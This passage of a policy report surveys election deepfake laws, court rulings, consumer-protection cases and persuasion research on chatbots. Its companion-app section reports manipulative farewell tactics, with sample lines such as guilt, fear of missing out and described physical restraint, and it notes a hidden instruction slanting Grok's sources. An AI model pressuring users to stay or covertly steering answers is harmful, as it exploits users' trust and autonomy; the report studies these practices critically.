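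The laws combine the same few elements in different ways. The information in the table comes mainly from Axios and from MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*.

| Element | Common approach | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | The law applies for 90 days before an election. | Texas uses 30 days. Maryland's law applies all year. |
| State of mind | States differ. Some require intent to deceive. | In others it is enough that the distributor should have known the material was fake. |
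| Label | A deepfake is lawful if it carries a clear disclosure. | Colorado also wants the tool and the time of creation in the file's metadata. Minnesota, Texas and Maryland ban deepfakes instead of relying on labels. |
| Satire | The law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would take for real. | Many states add an explicit exception for satire. |

MultiState also counts Oregon among the states with outright bans, though Axios does not.

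Several of these features address objections that judges had raised to Ohio's law on campaign lies. Whether a candidate spoke the words on a recording is usually a matter of fact. The time window keeps the restriction short, but fakes can spread freely in the months before it opens. Minnesota has already had to lengthen its window, adding the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and the whole period of absentee voting.

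### California's two defeats

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement for Vice President Kamala Harris. An AI copy of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without saying that it was. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video, and on 17 September he signed two bills against election deepfakes. Kohls sued the same day. The satirical site The Babylon Bee, X and others later also challenged the laws.

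AB 2655 required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Judge John Mendez struck it down in August 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). He relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. That ground doesn't depend on whether deepfakes are protected speech, and it would block almost any state from making platforms police them. It would give a chatbot company less protection, because the company's own model writes the words.

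According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, AB 2839 prohibited anyone from knowingly distributing, with malice, certain materially deceptive election content, including deepfakes, within 120 days before an election and in some cases for 60 days after it. Satirists could avoid liability by adding a label, but Kohls said the label would have been too large to fit on his videos.

In Mendez (2025), in *Kohls v. Bonta*, the judge blocked this law on free speech grounds. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by the group that represents Kohls, summarises his reasons:

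- The law discriminated between viewpoints and failed strict scrutiny, because it restricted far more speech than the protection of elections required.
- California had chosen censorship without first relying on counterspeech and fact-checking.
- It allowed people to sue who had suffered no injury from the deepfake.
- A compulsory label on satire would "kill the joke".
- Its terms were too vague. The state itself could not say whether Kohls's video was illegal.

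California had replied that the law mostly required disclaimers and censored nothing. That argument is weak for a short comic video, because a notice that fills the screen changes the work. It is much stronger for a realistic fake not meant as a joke, and a state could have required a small label only on fakes of that kind.

The states also have a better argument than their record in court suggests. Voters expect candidates to exaggerate about each other and can discount it, but they have much less reason to discount what sounds like a recording of a candidate's own voice. When the National Labor Relations Board stopped policing lies in union elections, it kept an exception for forged documents for this reason. Public Citizen adds that a deepfake may appear hours before the vote, too late for anyone to debunk it. AB 2839 applied only to people who acted with malice, which in American law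 on public figures means knowing that something is false or not caring whether it is.

Mendez accepted that deepfakes "arguably pose significant risks to electoral integrity" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025), but thought the state could not address those risks through censorship. His preference for counterspeech is hardest to defend when a fake surfaces on the last evening of a campaign. His other objections concern how California drafted the law, and a legislature could fix most of them. A statute limited to realistic, unlabelled recordings that misstate when or whether people may vote would be far more likely to survive a court challenge.

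California appealed in September 2025. The briefs that the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute describes concern AB 2655 and Section 230, and the last is from March 2026. The Ninth Circuit had apparently not ruled by early December 2026, and both laws remained blocked.

### Minnesota's law survives on procedure

Minnesota's 2023 statute makes it a crime to spread a deepfake of someone without their consent within 90 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The person spreading it must know, or have reason to know, that it is fake. A deepfake must be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows something that really happened. Candidates for state or local office who break the law forfeit the nomination or the office.

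Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video. They asked for a preliminary injunction to suspend the law while the case went on. The Eighth Circuit refused in February 2026, in a ruling that Reason's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes at length. Chief Judge Steven Colloton held that Kohls had no standing to sue because he had labelled the video as parody, so no reasonable person would take it for real and the statute did not apply to him. Franson did have standing because the copy she reposted had no label. But she had waited sixteen months to sue over a law she had voted for, and the court held that this delay justified refusing her an injunction.

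The odd result is that the same video is lawful when its maker posts it and arguably criminal when a legislator reposts it. In its petition for a rehearing, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word "parody" appeared in the title, not the video itself, so the label disappears as soon as someone shares the file. The court's reading also changes the effect of Minnesota's law, which WashU Law's *Political Media* describes as a ban that applies with or without disclosure. If a parody label is enough to exempt a video, satirists at least can treat the statute much like a labelling law.

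The Eighth Circuit did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Minnesota will have difficulty defending it, because the same court ruled in 2014 that no amount of tailoring could save the state's earlier law against campaign lies. The state also needs better evidence for its argument that counterspeech cannot defeat deepfakes, though the argument may be right. Its attorney general, Keith Ellison, submitted two expert declarations making that argument, but the trial judge threw one out because it cited an academic article that ChatGPT had invented, as the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) reports.

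The Eighth Circuit later refused a rehearing, and the trial court paused the case for possible coordination with a separate suit by X. Standing has also been an obstacle in that suit. Judge Laura Provinzino ruled in December 2025 that X had no standing to invoke Section 230 because it had not shown that it ever spreads deepfakes with the intent to influence an election. X's lawyer admitted as much, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X amended its complaint, and Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reported that Ellison asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss the new version as well. Minnesota's law therefore still appeared to be in force in December 2026, with its constitutionality undecided.

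### A labelling law in trouble

Montana took the milder approach of requiring labels. For its printed flyers, a political committee called Accountability in State Government had used AI to add pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates. Three of the candidates complained, and the state's Commissioner of Political Practices opened an investigation. The committee and its treasurer, a former legislator, went to federal court.

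On 16 September 2026 the judge granted the two plaintiffs a preliminary injunction against Montana's AI campaign ad law. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the judge reasoned that protecting elections is a compelling interest, but that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored. The judge granted the injunction even though the commissioner had said he would dismiss the complaints. The order protects only the two plaintiffs, who could run their AI advertisements in the midterm campaign, as Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*. Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else.

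This is a preliminary decision by one district judge, but it should worry more legislatures than the California rulings do, because most state laws rely on labels. It also suggests that judges will not automatically treat an AI label like the sponsor disclosures that the Supreme Court has upheld. A notice that a picture is fake undercuts the message, whereas telling voters who paid for a flyer adds a fact about its source.

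California and Hawaii have since tried rules that do not single out elections. California's AI Transparency Act, part of which took effect in August 2026, requires disclosure of AI-generated images in general. Hawaii passed a law in July against using deepfakes of people in advertisements without their consent. The Supreme Court's 2020 robocall decision gives some reason to think such laws are safer from First Amendment challenges, but a politician who used Hawaii's law against a satirical advertisement would probably still face one.

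### South Korea and Romania

In December 2023, South Korea passed a law banning realistic AI-generated audio, images and video for campaigning during the 90 days before an election. An American state almost certainly could not impose such a ban. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won. Outside that period, campaigns may use such material if they label it. The ban first applied to the parliamentary election of April 2024, and the election commission found 129 violations in less than three weeks.

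The Korean rule applies whether or not anyone is deceived. In the 2022 presidential race, Yoon Suk Yeol's campaign used an AI avatar of him, with his approval, to answer voters' questions. The same avatar would now be illegal in the last three months before an election, even if it were labeled and everything it said was true. The rule is easy to apply because officials don't have to determine whether anyone was fooled, but it also bans harmless uses.

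Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's whole presidential election on 6 December 2024, although it had no deepfake rule to apply. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had barely registered in polls, had come first in the November first round after declaring that he had spent nothing on his campaign. Intelligence documents that the president declassified described a coordinated effort to promote him on TikTok through paid influencers and networks of accounts. The court ruled two days before the run-off, when voting abroad had already begun. It held that non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, in breach of electoral law, had distorted the vote and the candidates' equality of opportunity. It also objected to undeclared funding.

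The judges treated damage to the electoral process as sufficient grounds for annulment, without trying to count changed votes. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's manipulation ban do not go that far. But the ruling is of little help to anyone drafting a rule on manipulative AI, because it mentions AI without identifying a particular system or message, and the documents were mostly about hidden payment and coordinated accounts. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, warned that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances and should not rely on classified intelligence alone. If a court can only annul an election or do nothing, it has no suitable response to a chatbot that shifts a few thousand votes.

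### Brazil and the chatbot that recommends a candidate

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court writes many of the country's election rules itself. For the 2024 municipal elections, it banned deepfakes, required notices on AI-made campaign material, and barred campaigns from using bots that simulate a conversation with the candidate. In March 2026, ahead of that October's general election, it unanimously approved stricter rules (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). No one may publish new synthetic content that uses the image or voice of a candidate or public figure from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. The court's published text (TSE, 2026) applies this ban even to labelled material.

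In September, during the campaign, Brazil's electoral court voted 5–2 to define a deepfake as realistic AI-made or AI-altered content that creates, reproduces or changes the image, voice or speech of any person, living, dead or fictional. Including fictional people goes further than American laws usually do, and could cover an invented nurse as well as a real doctor. The case involved Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, a presidential candidate. The judges voted 4–3 against punishing him, because the video at issue was for a private event before his candidacy became official, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026).

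Tech Policy Press' *Brazil is preparing for its first real AI election* explains that the 2026 rules also prohibit providers of AI tools from ranking, recommending or prioritising candidates or parties, expressing opinions about them or showing an electoral preference. No other law in this comparison contains such a ban. It applies even when a user asks for a recommendation, and whether or not there is a payment, a false statement or a fake voice. In a dispute over AI-generated content, judges may also require the person who posted it, and possibly the platform, to show how it was made, Courthouse News reported.

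The rules produce very different results for the invented chatbot. The table assumes the chatbot writes its messages as text and plays the doctor's clip shortly before the vote.

| Rule | Fake clip of the local doctor | False claim that the rival voted to close the hospital | Accurate message built around her father's death |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal ban on posing as a rival candidate | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
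| Minnesota's deepfake law | Covered, if the other conditions are met | Not covered | Not covered |
| South Korea's 90-day ban | Covered | Not covered, though a separate offence of false campaign statements may apply | Not covered |
| Brazil's rules for 2026 | Covered | Covered if the chatbot favours the candidate | Covered if the chatbot favours the candidate |

Deepfake laws do not apply to the last message because nothing in it is fake. The candidate did promise to save the hospital, the woman's father did die of a heart attack, and the chatbot does not impersonate anyone. If the campaign paid for the message, the EU's rules on political advertising would limit the use of her personal data, but American states have nothing similar for a private conversation. A legislature that wanted to cover the message would have to prohibit it on some ground other than falsehood, and an American court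 would then apply strict scrutiny to the law because it restricts true statements to voters.

Brazil prohibited chatbot recommendations to voters, which avoided the need to define manipulation. A regulator can test compliance by putting the same questions to a chatbot a few hundred times, without tracing its effect on any voter. Justice Dias Toffoli took a similar approach to bots that amplify campaign content, saying that the ban applies even when the content is true, according to the electoral court's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (TSE, 2026).

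Compliance was poor at first. The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reported that in April 2026, a month after the court approved the rules, chatbots were still telling Brazilians who the best candidate was. Compliance is difficult partly because models word their answers differently each time, so a company cannot simply delete the offending reply. It is also unclear when an accurate answer counts as favouring a candidate. If a voter asks which candidate has promised to keep the local hospital open, and only one has, an honest answer names only that candidate. A chatbot that refuses to answer withholds a fact the voter could have used to decide.

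## Consumer regulators and conversational AI, 2023–2026

Consumer regulators can act when a company misleads or pressures its own users, but they cannot tell companies what their chatbots may say about candidates, as Brazil's electoral court does. So far, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has mostly pursued companies for false claims about their AI products, not for what those products say to users. In July 2026 it proposed treating politically slanted answers as deception too, and critics objected that this would violate the First Amendment.

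### The FTC's warnings and cases

In May 2023, FTC attorney Michael Atleson warned companies in a blog post not to use generative AI to steer people into harmful decisions about their money, health or jobs. He wrote that manipulation could be deceptive or unfair if it led people to act against their own goals, and that users should be able to tell a chatbot's paid recommendations from its other answers. Both warnings would apply to the chatbot that sells the sleep programme. But staff blog posts are not legally binding, and the agency's later cases dealt with other problems.

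| Date | Target | What the FTC alleged or examined | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | DoNotPay | It sold a chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human one. | Deception |
| September 2024 | Rytr | Its writing tool could produce detailed fake reviews. | Unfairness, and giving others the means to deceive |
| April 2025 | Workado | It advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but a test put the figure at 53%. | Deception |
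| September 2025 | Seven chatbot companies | The effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers | None, because this was a study |
| September 2025 | Amazon | It enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. | A specific statute on online subscriptions, and unfairness |
| August 2026 | Cox Media Group and two other firms | They falsely claimed to offer an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". | Deception |
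| September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Possible harm to consumers | No charge yet |

The earlier AI cases were mostly about ordinary false advertising. Free Press (2026), an American media advocacy group, said they concerned deceptive claims about AI tools. According to TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, none of the FTC's consumer cases on AI appeared to have led to a ruling on the merits by a court, the commissioners or an administrative judge. Settlements show what the agency is willing to allege without establishing whether a judge would accept it.

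The Cox case came closest to the profiling that worries people about chatbots. The firms had marketed "Active Listening" as a way to target ads using conversations that people's devices picked up. The FTC (2026) announced final orders requiring them to pay a total of $930,000 for deceiving their customers. If the service had worked as advertised, the agency would have had to consider whether eavesdropping to target ads was unfair.

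Rytr is the only AI case in the table that relied on unfairness, and in December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against the company because it thought the order unduly burdened AI innovation. JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* quotes Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, who objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". The reversal makes the FTC less likely to pursue the model's supplier in the invented case just because another company used the model to manipulate customers.

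The Amazon settlement is probably a better guide to what the FTC could do about a chatbot that sells subscriptions, even though it did not concern a chatbot. Amazon agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1 billion and refunds of $1.5 billion. The agency relied mainly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which lets it seek penalties for a first offence, whereas a first breach of the general ban on deception usually carries none. If a customer told a chatbot to cancel her sleep programme and it kept pleading with her, the FTC could ask whether cancelling was as simple as the Act requires, without deciding whether the pleading was manipulative.

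The FTC's companion inquiry covered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency asked them how they test for harm to young users, how they make money from user engagement and what they do with personal information from conversations. It used its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so the inquiry did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

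The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic could lead to charges. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) summarises reports that the investigation began in the summer and concerned possible unfair or deceptive acts, though the agency had not said what conduct it was examining. In October the FTC subpoenaed both companies over safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The subpoenas suggest manipulative selling is not the agency's main concern.

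### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps respond when someone tries to leave. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations, so an app can often tell when it is about to lose a user's attention.

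The researchers then tested six popular apps. They had a language model play the user for four exchanges, then sent one of several prepared farewells. They collected 200 replies from each app and classified the emotional appeals by hand. Across five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a well-being app called Flourish, used none, so a companion app does not have to use these tactics.

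To measure the effect, the team had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built for the experiment. The participants then sent a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

| Tactic | Example | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average further messages | Average further time |
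|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | It asks whether she is leaving already. | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Claiming to suffer from neglect | It says it exists only for her and needs her. | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Pressing for a reply | It complains that it did not get an answer. | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Fear of missing out | It says it has one more thing to tell her. | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
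| Restraint | It describes grabbing her arm and says she isn't going. | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the farewell | It carries on as if she had not said goodbye. | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral goodbye | It wishes her a peaceful day. | None | 0.23 | 16 seconds |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. In the experiment, all five tactics kept people talking significantly longer than the neutral goodbye, but not because people were enjoying themselves. The promise of one more thing made people curious, while the other tactics led some to reply in anger. Many were just being polite. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

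This is good evidence that the tactics delay people, but weaker evidence that they cause harm. Even the most effective tactic kept people for less than two minutes on average, and the experiment did not measure spending. The participants were paid volunteers talking to an unfamiliar chatbot, so the results may not apply to someone who has confided in the same chatbot for months. In a second experiment, the promise of one more thing worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, but both are short compared with the relationships that companion apps encourage.

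In a final experiment, people who judged the same messages rated every tactic as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. But they thought a company that used the curiosity tactic deserved to be sued only slightly more than one that used the neutral message (17.2 versus 16.6 out of 100). The restraint tactic scored 37.4. A regulator that waited for complaints would probably hear most about the clumsiest tactics and little about the curiosity tactic, which worked best.

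### Would consumer law catch these tactics?

De Freitas and colleagues say the tactics align with an FTC staff report's description of dark patterns and with the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation, but this overstates the likelihood of enforcement. A staff report does not change the legal tests for deception and unfairness, and the AI Act's ban requires significant harm, which a minute of unwanted conversation would not normally cause.

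The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) has an easier starting point because the European Commission said in its 2021 guidance that continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, can be a transactional decision. Staying in a conversation could therefore count even if the user buys nothing. The table shows how the American and European rules would probably apply.

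| Tactic | FTC Act | UCPD |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | Probably lawful, because it makes no false claim and causes no substantial injury | Probably lawful unless the app keeps doing it |
| Claiming to suffer from neglect | Deceptive if reasonable users would believe the claim and act on it | Possibly undue influence, or misleading about the product |
| Pressing for a reply | Probably lawful | Possibly aggressive if persistent |
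| Fear of missing out | Deceptive if the app has nothing more to tell | Misleading under the same condition |
| Restraint | Probably lawful, because users can still close the app | Possibly aggressive, though few users would take the threat literally |
| Ignoring the farewell | Probably lawful when it only prolongs a chat | Possibly aggressive if persistent |

The FTC's unfairness power is little use here because it normally requires financial injury, and users can leave. The agency would have a stronger case if an app used the same tactics to sell paid features or to stop people cancelling a subscription. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) also treats disproportionate obstacles to ending a contract as a sign of an aggressive practice.

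### Companion laws and two Italian cases

New York and California have passed laws specifically for companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Operators must also tell users that the chatbot is not human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

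California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026. Operators must disclose that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must publish their procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. Their extra duties towards users they know to be minors include reminding them every three hours to take a break and taking reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. They need not wait for a regulator to act, as *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) points out.

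Neither law prohibits the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found. An early version of the California bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that provision. Reminders that a chatbot is artificial would probably help little, because participants in the experiment already knew they were talking to an AI and many still answered its pleas politely. The laws are more useful for preventing serious harm to people in crisis. They also apply to a companion that talks about politics, but would not stop it from recommending a candidate.

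European enforcement has also concentrated on simpler duties. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika €5 million, partly for inadequate age checks and regardless of whether the chatbot manipulated anyone. The authority also found that the company had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data.

Italy's competition and consumer authority investigated DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot provider, for failing to warn users clearly enough that its model could make things up. It closed the case in January 2026 after the company promised better warnings. The authority applied Italy's rules on unfair commercial practices, so the case shows European consumer law can govern how a provider describes a chatbot's reliability. But a general warning about errors would not excuse a company that instructed its chatbot to lie about a product, such as a sleep programme.

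### Advertising inside chatbots

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States who used the free version or the cheapest subscription. It labelled the advertisements and placed them below the chatbot's answers. It promised that advertisers would not influence the answers or see the conversations, but it used the topic of a conversation and, by default, the person's past chats to choose advertisements. It said advertisements would not appear near conversations about health, mental health or politics.

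Microsoft has put labelled advertisements in its chatbot since 2023 and does not accept political advertising. Meta announced that from December 2025 it would use conversations with its AI assistant to select advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, though not in the EU or Britain at first. It said it would leave out conversations about sensitive subjects, including health and political views. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its chatbot, Claude, would carry no advertisements.

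These policies would prevent some of the manipulation in the invented case. A label below an answer would disclose the hidden sponsor, and OpenAI's exclusions should keep advertisements for the sleep programme and the candidate out of the conversations where they would be most persuasive. Meta's exclusion offers less protection, because a campaign in the United States can still buy advertisements on Facebook, and a user's chats about hunting or childcare may help determine which ones she sees. That could help the campaign reach likely supporters without using any conversations about politics.

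The companies wrote these rules for themselves and can change them. Until they do, a broken promise could be a straightforward deception case for the FTC. If a company says that money does not affect its chatbot's answers and then sells advertisers more favorable ones, the agency can compare that promise with the company's advertising contracts. It used similar reasoning against Cambridge Analytica, which made a false promise about Facebook data.

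Commissions can be less visible than advertisements. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT, for which merchants paid a fee. OpenAI said it did not favor these products in search results, but that when several merchants sold the same product, it ranked them partly by whether they offered checkout in ChatGPT. This may be convenient for the buyer, but it also earns OpenAI money. The European Commission's November 2026 proposal includes rules for AI agents that shop for people.

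### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' responses to a request to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Three of the six chatbots asked had put Donald Trump last. Bailey suggested that this might breach the state's consumer protection law, and demanded internal records about how the companies selected or suppressed information. He wrote to Microsoft even though its chatbot had reportedly refused to produce a ranking.

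Bailey argued that the companies advertised their chatbots as sources of facts and then gave users biased opinions. That theory is a poor fit for a request to rank five presidents on antisemitism, because no test can establish the correct order and anyone who asks for a ranking is asking for a judgement. Consumer law could apply to a company that promised neutral answers while secretly instructing its chatbot to put one president last, but the ranking alone does not show that any company did this.

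The letters also illustrate the danger that Justice Breyer described in *Alvarez*. A Republican official used legal powers to demand explanations for unfavourable statements about a Republican president. Even without a lawsuit, a company might change its chatbot's answers to avoid the cost of responding. Bailey left office two months later to join the FBI, apparently without suing any of the four companies.

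### The FTC's proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 applied a similar theory at the federal level. It told the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models, according to IAPP's *Can the FTC Preempt State AI Laws*. The order gave the agency 90 days, but it took until 1 July 2026 to issue a proposal, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC had apparently not adopted a final version by early December.

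The argument for treating bias as a misdescription of the product has four steps:

1. AI companies tell consumers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best and most accurate answer.
2. Consumers reasonably expect this.
3. A company that secretly steers its system towards another objective makes the claim misleading.
4. The difference matters to people when they decide whether to use or pay for the system.

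Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) notes that the agency supports the first step of its theory by quoting the companies' own marketing. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the theory's limits. Ordinary hallucinations do not count, because the concern is deliberate steering, though a company could still deceive people about how often its model makes things up. A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but the disclosure has to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, and a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

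The theory has some merit, because a company that sells an impartial adviser and delivers a partisan one has misdescribed its product, much as Workado allegedly sold an unreliable detector as an accurate one. xAI promoted its chatbot, Grok, as truth-seeking. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok had an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. A regulator could compare an instruction like that with the company's advertising without deciding whether the accusations were true.

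The theory would also cover an operator that secretly took a campaign's money for a chatbot it presented as impartial. It would be harder to apply if the model had picked up a political preference in training that nobody intended, because the FTC's proposal targets deliberate steering. The EU's Political Advertising Regulation has a similar gap.

The FTC would often struggle to prove its case. Sayyed (2026) objects that the agency cannot assume that AI companies have implied such a promise. When a claim's meaning is not obvious, the FTC's 1983 test requires outside evidence, such as a survey, of how reasonable consumers understand it. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, complains that the proposal does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. The agency would have a stronger case against a company that made a specific promise. In October 2025,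 OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed any sign of political bias. Someone could test that figure, but only after agreeing with OpenAI on what counts as bias.

The proposal's argument for overriding state laws is weaker. The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI Act, which it thinks may push companies to alter answers to avoid discriminatory results. The agency argues that a company may deceive its users if it does this without telling them, even when it is trying to follow state law. But a company could usually obey both laws by disclosing the change. The International Center for Law & Economics knew of no relevant state law that made it impossible to comply with the FTC Act. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* likewise found an aggressive theory of deception in the proposal but no meaningful argument for overriding state laws.

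### The free-speech objection

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three American digital rights groups, urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that no neutral version of a language model exists for a company to distort. After its initial training, a model needs further training to become useful, and developers have to choose which answers to reward. Individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong, but the groups think it makes no sense to call a model's behaviour as a whole accurate.

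The groups regard those choices as protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media platforms engage in expression when they decide which posts to display and how to arrange them. Almost everyone would see it as censorship if an agency told newspapers that readers expect the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a permanent disclaimer. The groups compare the FTC's proposal to such an order.

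The FTC would probably reply, as Arnold & Porter expect, that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. This is a good argument when a company has made a specific promise, and the groups themselves accept that the agency can police marketing claims. The argument is much less convincing when the only promise is an implied one to give the "best output". To show that this promise was false, the agency would have to judge the AI's answers, and it would then be using a commercial claim to regulate political speech.

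The comparison with newspapers is also inexact. Readers can see what a newspaper prints and rivals can criticise it, while a chatbot's operator can give each user a different slant in private. That is a reason for more disclosure about chatbots, but it doesn't make officials better judges of political bias.

The examples in the FTC's proposal make the constitutional problem worse. The proposal warns against training a model to correct supposed "historical injustices" or to pursue "so-called 'equity'", mainly concerns of the political left. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that public comments would help the agency write a policy that advanced President Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that a later administration could use the same power against chatbots' answers on climate science or vaccines, and say they would oppose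 that too.

A narrower rule would avoid much of this trouble. The FTC could require companies to disclose when someone has paid for a chatbot's answer, and act against those that break specific promises of impartiality. Neither step would require it to decide which president was worst or which account of history was fair. But the agency would have little basis for a case against a company that made no such promise and simply preferred one candidate.

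## Experiments on how AI persuades, 2024–2026

Consumer law and the EU AI Act both depend on how people are likely to react to a technique. Since 2024, researchers have tested those reactions in experiments with more than 100,000 participants. Chatbots persuaded people in politics and in shopping, often without lies or personal data, and labels did little to prevent this. But researchers paid most participants to take part, and an eight-week test of covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use found almost no effect. Most of the experiments also measured both honest and dishonest persuasion, so a large effect does not by itself show manipulation.

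### Changing political opinions

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o raised their agreement by 11.8 points more than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

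In one experiment, researchers trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose the replies of a small model that anyone can download. With its replies chosen this way, the small model was as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. Rules that bind only the largest AI developers would therefore not cover some persuasive systems.

Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's support for candidates instead of policies, in a study that *Nature* published in 2025. Before the 2024 American election, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about six minutes of conversation moved support by nearly four points out of 100, considerably more than campaign video ads usually do. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and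 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points. Americans may have been harder to move because they already knew a lot about both candidates.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 text conversations without being told whether they were talking to a human or a machine. On British policy issues, AI beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, winners of an online persuasion tournament by 5.6 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Further coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place narrowed the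 gap but did not close it.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The experiment also had the humans type to strangers, so it does not show that a chatbot would be more persuasive than a friend talking in person.

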